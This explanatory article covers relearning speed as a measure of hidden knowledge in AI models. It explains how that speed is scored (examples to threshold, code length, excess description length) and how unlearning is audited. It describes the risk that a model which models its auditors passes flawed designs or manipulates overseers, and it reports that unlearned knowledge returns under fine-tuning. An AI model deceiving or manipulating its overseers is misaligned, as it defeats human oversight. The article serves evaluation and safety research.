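# Relearning speed as a measure of what an AI model knows about humans

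## Why measure how quickly a model learns about people?

Relearning speed measures how much training an AI model needs to gain or regain an ability it does not show. An evaluator trains a model on examples of a task it fails at and counts how many it needs before it succeeds. If a few are enough, the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Researchers have used the method mainly on models whose developers tried to make them forget a subject. They could also use it on a model whose developers tried to keep it ignorant of how people think, choose and feel, and of how to fool them.

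### The case for leaving people out

Few AI systems fit that description. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and their developers usually train them further on human ratings. The idea of keeping knowledge of people out of AI comes from AI safety research. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, urged their colleagues to put more effort into advanced AI that works well without any model of humans. By a human model they meant anything a system learns that stands in for what people want, approve of or do, such as a network that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

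One of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments is about audits. Suppose a developer wants an advanced system to design the public transport of a new city, but is not certain that the system is safe. The developer first tests it on invented cities, then on stranger invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with figures and reasons. They think that whether this is enough to go ahead and build a design depends heavily on whether the system has a model of the people reading the designs. A system with knowledge only of transport can make a design look good mainly by making it good. If the system also has knowledge of what its judges find convincing, it can use that to make a design look good, and the judges cannot tell from the design which method it used.

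As a hypothetical example, two systems that are equally competent at transport each produce 100 designs, 40 of them good, and the auditors approve all the good ones. The first system models only transport, and 6 of its 60 bad designs pass by chance, so 40 of its 46 approved designs are good. The second system also models its auditors and gets 40 of its 60 bad designs approved, so only 40 of its 80 approved designs are good. Approval therefore raises the auditors' confidence that a design is good from 40% to 87% for the first system, but only to 50% for the second.

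Kumar and Garrabrant describe this loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. The more information a system's outputs share with the auditors' own judgement, the less independent the audit is. They compare this to an exam. If a student studies past papers instead of the material, the mark reflects skill at passing the exam rather than knowledge of the material, and the gap between the two tends to grow as marks go up. Leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem, because developers who repeatedly reject flawed designs and repair the system will come to favour versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this pressure as weaker, because it acts only when people step in between versions and not continually inside the system.

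Their other main worry is manipulation. A developer may have the right theory of a safe system and still build it wrongly, so it would be good if systems a bug or two away from the intended one were harmless too. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that this holds for a system with an accurate model of people. Such a system could predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react, and they consider it very close in "design space" to a system that manipulates them. OpenAI once had a small accident of this general kind. While its engineers were training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent text of the sort that the raters had marked lowest.

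Knowledge that helps a model portray people can also help it manipulate them. *HumanLLM* (2026) trained language models on patterns from human psychology to make them more convincing as human characters. Those patterns include deference to authority, reciprocity and conformity, which standard persuasion techniques also rely on. The paper's ethical statement advises against using the models for automated negotiation, political messaging or customer manipulation.

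Critics have still found the idea of closeness vague. For example, a police analyst could fit a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve without coming close to building software that plans the perfect crime. Garrabrant later made the idea more exact by defining it in terms of how well an observer can tell two kinds of system apart by looking inside them. A good inspection method may be able to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but reasoning about people to help them may look nearly the same as reasoning about people to fool them.

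*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) describes a concrete version of the proposal, called STEM AI. The developer trains a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspects its internals to make sure it is not thinking about anything else. Hubinger expects such a model to be far less able to trick people.

### What it would cost

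Hubinger also describes two drawbacks. Confining the system to technical problems limits its uses, although curing major illnesses would still be a large benefit. And a system that must not think about humans cannot help align later AI systems with them. It could produce powerful technology that makes the next AI easier to build without making that AI any safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant note that a machine that proves theorems does not by itself produce a future that anyone wants. Somebody has to turn human wishes into tasks that make no reference to humans. They also note that human-made tasks contain information about people. Designing a transport system partly concerns the people who will use it, and even an abstract puzzle reflects whoever designed it. Knowledge of humans is therefore a matter of degree, and how much a system has probably depends more on its job than on its training method.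 A physics system needs little of this knowledge, while a sales system needs a great deal.

The main objection to building AI without a model of humans is that it makes oversight harder. Several leading plans for supervising very capable AI depend on humans judging how a system reasons as well as what it produces. In one of them, debate, two systems argue before a human judge. Feedback on reasoning carries a good deal of information about the people who give it, and a system trained on it will absorb some of that information. A developer who wants no human model must therefore give up much of this feedback and judge the system by its results. The system then has to discover its own way of reasoning, by something like evolution, and may settle on one that nobody understands.

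Garrabrant concedes this drawback but replies that the two dangers differ in kind: a system that reasons about physics in an alien way, and one that reasons more familiarly but knows its overseers well enough to deceive them. Nobody can yet say which is worse, and safety researchers have put most of their effort into the approach that relies on human models. He thinks technical systems without human models have only a small chance of being enough to secure a good future, but considers that chance worth pursuing because he is not satisfied with any of the alternatives.

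That seems a fair defence of doing the research, but it depends on a reliable way to check what the system knows about people. A developer who gives up oversight to get an ignorant system, and then cannot establish that it is ignorant, has done so for nothing. Sceptics add that a much more capable system with aims of its own would have a reason to find out about the humans around it, and might do so very quickly. So a developer needs to know both how little the system knows about people and how fast that could change.

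### Having the knowledge and showing it

Five skills matter most here because manipulation draws on all of them: tracking what other people believe, predicting what they will choose, reading their emotions, persuading them and deceiving them. These skills overlap. Deceiving someone means giving them a false belief and foreseeing what they will do with it, so deception requires at least the first two.

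Current models have much of this. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents of three levels of sophistication. It adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and it did better than the human participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which each tenfold increase in training computation made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. Training them on whether users were convinced made them more persuasive still.

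Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind, and their classic test of it is the false-belief story. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used stories like this one. David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. Where does he think it is? The answer is the garage, and readers who answer "the fridge" have confused what David believes with what they know.

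Each such story is paired with a version in which the first character is present for the move, which changes the right answer. The researchers also varied which place the story mentions first. A model that always picks the original place, or always the first one mentioned, gets exactly half of the passages right. They gave 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places in each passage. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, and people 82.7%.

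The average model's score in that sample does not show that it knew next to nothing about beliefs. A restricted model, which its developers trained to lack some body of knowledge, could get the same score either because the knowledge is absent or because the test fails to bring it out. In the second case, the knowledge is called latent, meaning that the model has it but does not show it in its ordinary answers.

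Another experiment by Sohail and colleagues shows how much a model's score can depend on its instructions. In the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect, and the employee does well by guessing what the employer will do. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as the employee, earned an average of 18.5 points a round, far below the human players. The researchers then had it predict the employer's move before each choice. Its average rose to 27.8, level with the humans, although the model itself had not changed. But a better score does not always mean that the new instructions drew out knowledge the model already had. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more under them, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

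*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Researchers gave them stories in which a character holds a false belief, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes' results suggested that the models represented the character's belief separately from what was true. When the researchers shifted the internal activity in a direction a probe had found, performance changed, even on theory-of-mind tasks that the probe had not been trained on. But the representation of the character's belief shifted with changes of wording that should have made no difference.

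Test scores can also overstate what a model knows about people. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a standard story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. The language models of the time failed on changes like this one, which suggests that some of their earlier correct answers came from familiarity with the story's structure. Later models do better, although *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that even the best of them are still brittle under simple changes.

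### Twenty examples or twenty thousand

Measuring how quickly a model learns can show more than its score alone, but explaining how requires a few definitions. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. A model that gives "garage" and "fridge" a probability of one half each has a loss of 1 bit on David's story every time. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

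Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. In in-context learning, the examples go into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model learns the task from them without any change to its weights.

Suppose two restricted models both score 50% on false-belief stories. An evaluator fine-tunes each model on new stories labeled with the correct answers and periodically tests it on other, unseen stories. One model reaches 90% after 20 examples, while the other needs 20,000. The evaluator would be unwise to treat them alike just because their scores matched before training.

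Twenty short stories could hardly teach a learner who knew nothing about human life that people find out where things are by looking, that a belief stays the same until something corrects it, and that people act on their beliefs even when they are wrong. The model that needed only 20 stories probably already had most or all of these ideas but hadn't connected them to the task, though an unusually quick learner might do as well without them. The model that needed 20,000 had much more to learn. Psychologists have long measured human forgetting in a similar way, by how much less effort a person needs to learn something a second time.

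The gap also bears on the sceptics' worry. David's story is about 100 tokens long, so 20 such stories come to about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages, and 20,000 come to about two million, or roughly fifteen long novels. If in-context learning follows the same pattern as fine-tuning, which is a separate question, the quick model could learn about false beliefs in a single conversation.

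## How is speed of learning turned into a number?

Comparing two curves measures the difference between learning from 20 stories and learning from 20,000. To draw each curve, an evaluator trains copies of a model on different numbers of examples, tests each copy on questions it has not seen, and plots the average test loss against the number of training examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues call this plot the loss-data curve in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020). *L*(*n*) is the average test loss after *n* examples, so *L*(0) is the loss before any fine-tuning.

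The curve starts low or falls steeply if the model already knows the subject, and stays high for a long time if it doesn't. The usual measures of learning speed all reduce this curve to a single number, but they use different parts of it, so they can rank the same two models differently.

To draw the curve, Whitney and colleagues used only 10 to 20 training-set sizes, spaced closely together at the small end. They repeated each size with four or eight random samples, because a lucky sample can make a model look like a faster learner than it is. They trained small classifiers on the internal features of different networks to compare those features, but the same kind of curve also describes the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

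### Examples to threshold

The simplest measure fixes a target loss in advance, called the tolerance and written ε, and counts the examples a model needs to reach it:

*N*(ε) = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ ε

Whitney and colleagues call this count the ε sample complexity, or more plainly, "examples to threshold". The target can also be an accuracy, like the 90% in the case of the 20 stories. If the data run out before the model reaches the target, the evaluator can report only that it needs more than *n* examples. Researchers who study models trained without a particular subject use a similar measure, tokens to parity, in which the target is the performance of an otherwise identical model trained with that subject included.

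Comparing the two models' scores after training both on, say, 100 examples would be easier, but it can put them in the wrong order. Whitney and colleagues show this with a puzzle about parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. In a version with concrete numbers, a lamp is wired to 20 switches, but only a secret few affect it. The lamp is on when an odd number of those few are up. One learner never sees the switches and gets only a hint about whether the lamp is on. The hint is right 90% of the time, so this learner scores 90% from the start and never improves.

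The other learner sees all 20 switches. Each observation gives it one equation about which switches matter, and it needs 20 independent equations to solve the puzzle, which takes about 22 observations on average if the switches are set randomly. After 10 observations it does no better than guessing, and after 30 it almost certainly gets every answer right. The learner with the hint therefore does better on a test after 10 observations, and the one with the switches does better after 30. Which one counts as faster depends on the tolerance, because the hint is enough to reach 85% accuracy but never 95%.

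Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. They trained classifiers to recognise handwritten digits from raw pixels, from the features of a network trained on photographs, and from eight-number summaries of the images, produced by a network that had learned to redraw digits. With 60 training examples, the summaries gave the lowest loss, 0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for the pixels. With about 32,000 examples they gave the highest, 0.13 against 0.05 and 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.1, the photograph features needed about 3,400 examples, the pixels needed nearly all 32,000, and the summaries never reached that tolerance. With only 60 examples available, the number needed is reported as "more than 60" for all three, which is correct because no classifier had yet learned the task.

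### Code length

Examples to threshold doesn't reflect the shape of the learning curve before it crosses the threshold. Two models that cross after 60 examples get the same count, even if one was almost there after five. Code length uses the whole curve. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to modern neural networks, using an older idea from statistics and data compression.

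Suppose two people have identical copies of a model, the same list of questions and the same training procedure, but only one of them has the answers. She sends them to the other one at a time. If the model gives an answer probability *p*, a good code can transmit it in about −log₂ *p* bits, which is exactly the model's loss on that answer. After each answer, both people train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, and on the whole they predict the next answer a little better. The code length is the total number of bits she sends:

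*C*(*n*) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* before the model has trained on it. On average ℓᵢ equals *L*(*i* − 1), so the code length is the area under the loss-data curve from zero to *n*.

The natural baseline is a model that gives every answer equal probability and never learns. With *K* possible answers, it needs log₂ *K* bits per question, or 1 bit for a yes-or-no question. Encoding the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits this way takes 199 kilobits. Blier and Ollivier encoded the same labels in 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of that, with a network that learned as it went. Sending the network itself would have taken far more bits, since a million weights stored at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits.

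Evaluators don't retrain a large model after every answer. Blier and Ollivier retrained at a few points and used each version of the model to predict the next block of data. The simpler method in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) is to run ordinary training and, during the first pass through the data, add up the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. The evaluator can then get the code length from the training log.

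These versions also differ in the first block of answers, which Blier and Ollivier score as random guesses and Donoway and colleagues score using the model's own predictions. Donoway and colleagues' method suits a test of existing knowledge better, because what a model knew beforehand affects the first few answers most.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, show why it is useful to measure how hard a task is to learn as well as the final score. They trained classifiers to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using features from an early language model called ELMo. They also trained them on a meaningless version of the task, introduced by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, in which each word got a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. With features from ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier scored 96.3% on the random labels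 and 93.7% on the real ones, which would suggest that the features held more about the random labels. But the code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, was 302 kilobits for the random labels and only 173 for the real ones, because the classifier had to memorise the random ones word by word. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten different classifier settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of the ten settings, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

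### Subtracting the part nobody could learn

Code length is also flawed, because it keeps growing after the model has stopped learning. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected code length into the randomness of the data, which adds bits even for a perfect predictor, and the model's remaining error. If some stories are ambiguous enough that an ideal reader would still average 0.3 bits per question, then 1,000 questions add 300 bits to every model's total, and a useful measure has to subtract them.

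Whitney and colleagues do it with the tolerance. Their surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε:

*S*(ε) = the sum over *i* = 1, 2, 3, … of max(0, *L*(*i* − 1) − ε)

In principle the sum never ends, but if the curve keeps falling, every term after it crosses the horizontal line at height ε is zero. *S*(ε) is then the area between the curve and that line, and *N*(ε) is the point where they meet. If the data run out before the curve reaches the line, the sum so far is a lower bound on *S*(ε).

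Donoway and colleagues need no target. Their excess description length subtracts what the finished model would pay for the same number of new questions:

*E* = *C*(*n*) − *n* × *L*(final)

*L*(final) is the test loss after all training, including any further passes through the same data. *E* is interpreted as the amount of information the model took from its training examples and that also helps it with new ones.

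*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar area as a measure of the complexity of what the model learned, so a simple solution is one that a model learns from few examples. The paper also notes that training a model before fine-tuning makes this area smaller, because the weights already contain some of the structure. A test of hidden knowledge relies on this effect. But Qiu and colleagues caution that the subtraction gives only a rough estimate of what a model has stored, since nobody could rebuild the model from that many bits.

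A model's ability can improve a lot even when the excess is small. Suppose a model has eight possible readings of what a task requires, and each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining readings. Three answers, worth 3 bits in total, leave one reading, and the model may then get every later question right. Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to explain how a few examples can transform a model that already has an ability. They also expect excess per example to change differently with the size of the training set depending on whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one.

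### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a restricted model, its unrestricted twin, and an untrained network with random weights. Each model trains on 100 yes-or-no questions about what characters in stories believe, in five batches of 20. The figures, which are invented, give each model's average loss per question, in bits, just before it trains on each batch, and its test loss at the end.

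| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Unrestricted twin | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Untrained network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The restricted model's code length is 20 × (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.40) = 70 bits. The finished model would need 100 × 0.30 = 30 bits for 100 new questions, so the restricted model's excess is 40 bits. Only the first three batches exceed the tolerance of 0.5, so its surplus is 20 × (0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) = 22 bits. The same calculations for the other two models give the following results.

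| | Code length | Excess | Surplus above 0.5 | Examples to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model | 70 bits | 40 bits | 22 bits | 60 |
| Unrestricted twin | 37 bits | 7 bits | 2 bits | 20 |
| Untrained network | 97 bits | 7 bits | at least 47 bits | more than 100 |

The twin and the untrained network have the same low excess because excess measures only what a model learned during training. The twin had little left to learn, while the untrained network had nearly everything to learn and learned almost none of it, perhaps only that about two thirds of the answers were "yes". An evaluator who looked only at the excess could mistake a network with no knowledge of people for one that had little left to learn about them.

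Surplus separates the two, 2 bits against at least 47, because it measures the distance to a fixed goal. Donoway and colleagues work out how excess and surplus are related. If 0.30 is the best loss that any model can reach on these questions, the untrained network ends 0.60 bits above that on each question, or 60 bits over 100 questions. Adding those 60 bits to its excess of 7 gives its surplus above 0.30 over the same questions, 67 bits. The restricted model and its twin both end at 0.30, so for each of them, excess equals surplus above 0.30.

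Since the evaluator measured the loss only every 20 questions, the counts in the last column are approximate. The restricted model's loss crossed 0.5 between its 41st and 60th examples.

The surpluses are only useful if the tolerance is sensible. At 0.95 the three surpluses are 1, 0 and 2.6 bits, and the untrained network seems to have solved the task. At 0.25 no model reaches the tolerance, so all three surpluses are lower bounds. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the available data and using its loss as the tolerance, so that at least one model has reached it. For a practical system, they would base the tolerance on what the system has to do. In a check on knowledge of people, the obvious candidates are the level the unrestricted twin reaches and the level at which the skill would start to be dangerous. The evaluator should fix the tolerance before the results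 come in.

The untrained network also provides a baseline for calculating savings, the share of the original effort that relearning spares. Savings equal 1 − (effort for this model ÷ effort for a learner starting from nothing). With effort measured in surplus, savings are at least 1 − 22/47, or 53%, for the restricted model and at least 96% for the twin. These are minimums because the untrained network never reached the tolerance, so its true surplus is higher than 47 bits.

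### What else changes the result

All of these numbers depend on the training procedure as well as the model. Donoway and colleagues show that two training procedures can give different excesses for the same model and data. With a tenth of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, a model can reach the same test loss but produce a longer code because it improved more slowly. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same procedure for each.

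That rule can make the restricted model look more ignorant than it is, because the chosen procedure may suit its twin better. If the concern is how quickly someone could teach a model to manipulate people, the evaluator should try several procedures and report the fastest. A count of 20,000 examples shows only that 20,000 are enough with the procedure used, and a better procedure might need far fewer.

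The figures in the worked example are averages, and a single run would vary around them by chance, especially in a small test. A model with an average loss of 0.3 bits loses almost nothing on most answers and about 4 bits on an occasional surprising one. Over 100 questions, the code length therefore varies by roughly 9 bits between runs, so an excess of 7 bits in one run can't be distinguished from zero, but an excess of 40 bits can. Donoway and colleagues show that this variation grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so it matters less in longer tests, and they recommend reporting the uncertainty. Evaluators can also average over several random orders of the questions.

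A model may also reach the target without learning the skill. Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, each digit had a colour that often matched the right answer. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so the networks relied on it when they had few examples and switched to shape only when they had more. The code lengths of the competing solutions predicted the training set size at which networks would switch from one feature to another, and the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.98. False-belief stories could have the same problem if the right answer is usually the first place mentioned, because examples to threshold will then measure how fast the model learns to pick the first place. Trott and colleagues' passages avoid this by varying the order of the two places.

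A mixed set of questions can also hide learning. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions lowers the average loss by only π × Δ. Suppose a test covers the five social skills, one question in ten is about deception, and fine-tuning changes only the loss on those questions, from 1 bit to zero. The average loss then falls by only 0.1 bits. A separate curve for each skill would show the full 1-bit drop.

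### The random-label check

Donoway and colleagues propose testing the set-up by replacing the right answers with random ones and training the model as before. Random answers contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so the excess should be close to zero. A model that starts out undecided has a loss of 1 bit on each new answer, or 100 bits over 100 questions. After training, its loss on each unseen question is still 1 bit, so the excess is 100 − 100 = 0 bits, even if the model has memorised every training answer. In their experiments on language models, shuffling the answers brought the excess close to zero. A clearly positive result on random answers would mean that something other than the subject was adding to the excess.

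This works only because the final loss is measured on unseen questions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar measure called regret, which instead subtracts the finished model's loss on its own training examples. A model that has memorised 100 random yes-or-no answers has a training loss close to zero, so its regret is close to 100 bits. Because regret counts memorised answers as learning, it would be a misleading measure of how much a model has learned about people. It is useful for studying generalisation, though. In image classifiers it correlated at 0.9 or more with the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

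Even a sound set-up may not give exactly zero. Donoway and colleagues assume that a model starts by giving every answer equal probability, and many models do not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% before any training, and the random answers are half yes and half no. Its average loss starts at 1.32 bits per question rather than 1. If it takes 20 questions to lose this bias, it accumulates an excess of about 6 bits without learning anything about the subject.

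*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize? (2026)* reports a larger effect of this kind in a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Researchers trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on sequences of random tokens. New random sequences then took about 840 bits each to encode, down from 1,068, because the adapter had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, even though no random sequence contains information about another. An evaluator can therefore use the excess on random answers as a baseline and measure how far the real answers rise above it.

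The excess can also fall below zero. If training goes on too long, a model that has memorised random answers may also become confident about new questions, which raises its final test loss above 1 bit. With a final loss of 1.5 bits per question, the excess on 100 questions would be 100 − 150 = −50. Stopping training when the loss on held-out questions stops falling avoids most of this.

### Learning how to answer

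Fine-tuning partly teaches a model what an answer should look like, such as "The answer is yes" where it would otherwise have written a paragraph. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn a format faster than a skill, so the curve can begin with a sharp drop unrelated to the skill.

The effect can outweigh everything else. Suppose that in the worked example the format adds 4 bits per question in the first batch, 0.5 bits in the second and nothing after that, for both the restricted model and its twin. Each excess rises by 90 bits, to 130 for the restricted model and 97 for the twin, so the ratio between them shrinks from nearly 6:1 to about 4:3. Surplus above 0.5 rises from 22 to 112 bits for the restricted model and from 2 to 89 for the twin. An evaluator who watched only the first 40 questions would see the restricted model's loss fall from 5.0 to 0.7 bits, and could easily mistake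 this for quick learning about other people's beliefs.

Donoway and colleagues recommend either counting the loss only on the tokens that contain the answer or teaching the format beforehand with instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Scoring only the answer token can still include a little loss from the format. For example, a model that splits half its probability evenly between "yes" and "no" and gives the other half to openings such as "Well" has a loss of 2 bits on the answer, when it should have 1. Comparing only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, as Trott and colleagues did with the two places in each story, removes this extra loss.

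## What have relearning tests found in systems that seem to have forgotten?

The measures described so far assume that knowledge a learner cannot show still speeds up its learning. The oldest evidence for this comes from *Memory* (1885), in which the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported experiments on himself.

### Savings

Ebbinghaus memorised rows of 13 meaningless syllables until he could recite each row twice without a mistake. After 20 minutes to 31 days, he relearned them to the same standard. A recall test gives a score of zero once a person can no longer produce a row. Ebbinghaus instead measured savings, the fraction of the original learning time that he saved when relearning. This is (*L* − *L*ₜ) ÷ *L*, where *L* is the original learning time and *L*ₜ is the relearning time.

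*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives the example of someone who needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later, saving 5 of the 25 repetitions, or 20%. Ebbinghaus saved 58% after 19 minutes, 33.7% after a day and about a fifth after a month. Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself and got similar results.

This is the same calculation as for the restricted model in the worked example, except that Ebbinghaus was his own control. His first attempt showed how long he took to learn the rows from scratch. An evaluator with a finished AI model usually has no such record and has to get *L* from a different model, so the result depends on which model they choose.

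Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, showed that savings equal the fraction of a memory's strength that remains, if each second of study adds the same amount of strength. If a fraction *f* is left after a day, relearning only has to replace the missing part. That takes (1 − *f*) × *L* seconds, where *L* is the original study time, so the savings are exactly *f*, however strong the memory was at first.

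They checked the assumption of steady learning against another of Ebbinghaus's experiments, in which he went through the rows a fixed number of times and a day later studied them until he could recite them. A set of six longer rows took him 1,270 seconds to learn from scratch. Going through a set 32 times on the first day took about 1,286 seconds. If that saved him 33.7% of those seconds on the second day, he would need about 837 seconds to learn the set. He needed 863 seconds.

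Neural networks rarely learn this steadily. The learner in the lamp puzzle makes no progress in its first ten observations, then solves the puzzle by about the thirtieth. Savings of 50% are therefore evidence that a network retains something from earlier training, but they don't show that it retains half the knowledge.

### Recovering what nobody practised

Ebbinghaus always relearned the rows he had forgotten, but Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that a neural network could also recover items it had not practised again. They taught a small network 100 random pairs, each linking one string of ten zeros and ones to another. Then they trained it on five new pairs without rehearsing the original 100, which damaged its memory of them. When they retrained it on 50 of the original pairs, its errors on the other 50 fell almost as fast early in the retraining.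 This happened even when they retrained it on only 10.

Because the pairs were random, the practised pairs contained no information about the others, so the improvement on the unpractised pairs had to come from information still stored in the weights.

A network with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is the sum of the weights whose inputs are switched on, and the weights start at 2 and 3. Pair A switches on both inputs and should give 5. Pair B switches on only the first and should give 2. Later training shifts the weights to 3 and 3.5, so A gives 6.5 and B gives 3. Retraining on A alone lowers both weights, because both contributed to the error. Once each has fallen by 0.5, A gives 5.5 and B gives 2.5, so B is closer to its correct answer even though only A was retrained.

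Practising A doesn't always help B. If the later training had shifted the weights to 1.5 and 4, practising A would have made B worse. But if the shift is equally likely to go in any direction, practising A helps B in three cases out of four. With more pairs, the effect adds up. Hinton and Plaut considered a simple network that has learned 100 pairs and then had its weights randomly changed. They calculated that at the start of retraining on 50 pairs, each of the other 50 should improve about 94% as much as a practised one. The benefit shrinks as retraining goes on.

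### Speech models that switched languages

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) moved from random pairs to a more complex skill, testing whether a speech recognition model keeps anything of a language it has lost. They modelled the experience of children adopted abroad, who often grow up with no memory of their first language. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned the sounds of Korean unusually fast, although the Swedish group did worse than other Swedes at judging Korean grammar.

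The researchers trained models on recordings in one language, such as German, and then abruptly switched to another, such as French. To track the loss of German, they had the models predict the next piece of a German sentence from the audio and the preceding text. After 4,000 training steps in French, accuracy had fallen to 25.9%. Accuracy with randomly shuffled audio was 25.4%, so the models were relying almost entirely on the text.

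Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German again, and the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had trained only on French.

That comparison alone can't show that the models had kept any German, because practice with any earlier language, especially one related to German, might make a model better at learning a new one. So the researchers also trained models on English, which belongs to the same language family as German, before switching them to French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer steps than these English-first models, which had no earlier training in German.

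If the French-only models need 1,000 steps, the German-first models need 857 and the English-first models about 983. Earlier training on a related language accounts for about 17 of the 143 steps saved, and the other 126 or so depend on earlier training on German itself.

Comparing the models' internal activity separated the two effects less clearly. The researchers measured how closely each model's activity resembled that of a German-only model, beyond the resemblance expected between models of two different languages. The German-first models scored 8.3% and the English-first models 6.3%, but the margins of error overlapped.

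The internal comparison did suggest that the trace was concentrated in the first four of the twelve layers that process sound, below the layers that best distinguish one speech sound from another. To test whether these layers caused the faster relearning, the researchers swapped groups of layers between German-first and French-only models. They briefly retrained parts of the swapped layers on French so that they worked with the layers around them, and then taught every model German. Swapping the first four layers left the smallest gap in learning speed. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but their results section supports only the claim that the gap was smallest. Either way, much of what survived seems to have been basic information about sound, and the models had to rebuild most of the rest.

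A saving of 14.3% is also small enough to miss. An evaluator who had only the German-first model's relearning curve would see that it took 857 steps to reach 70% and would have no reason to think that was fast.

### How evaluators test unlearning

The speech models lost German as a side effect of learning French. Developers of language models sometimes want a finished model to lose something specific, such as a person's private details, a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. Changing the weights so that the model no longer shows that knowledge is called unlearning. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on the unwanted text instead of reducing it. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

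A relearning test checks whether the knowledge is gone. In a hypothetical case, a model answers 80% of four-choice questions about a subject correctly. After unlearning, it scores 25%, the same as guessing, while its scores on other subjects barely change. An evaluator then fine-tunes it on a small set of examples, and its score on the original subject rises to 70%.

To interpret the 70%, the evaluator needs to know how a model without the knowledge would respond to the same fine-tuning. The ideal reference is a model retrained from scratch on all the original data except the unwanted material. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) calls this exact unlearning. Data filtering, which leaves material out before a model is first trained, gives the same kind of model. If the reference model's score rises from 25% to 35%, the examples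 can account for about 10 points of the recovery, and the other 35 points probably come from knowledge still in the unlearned model. But retraining a large language model costs so much that evaluators rarely have this reference.

Relearning tests use fine-tuning because gentler methods can miss knowledge that remains in a model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that the score of a language model called Yi-6B on the forgotten material fell from 78.90 to about zero after unlearning. Prompts designed to draw the material out, and five examples placed in the prompt, left the score at 0.03 or lower. Fine-tuning brought it back to 78.21.

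### The objection that the test teaches

Fine-tuning on the forgotten material can also reteach it. If an evaluator trains a model on 100 questions about a subject and the model can then answer them, this shows very little about what the model knew beforehand.

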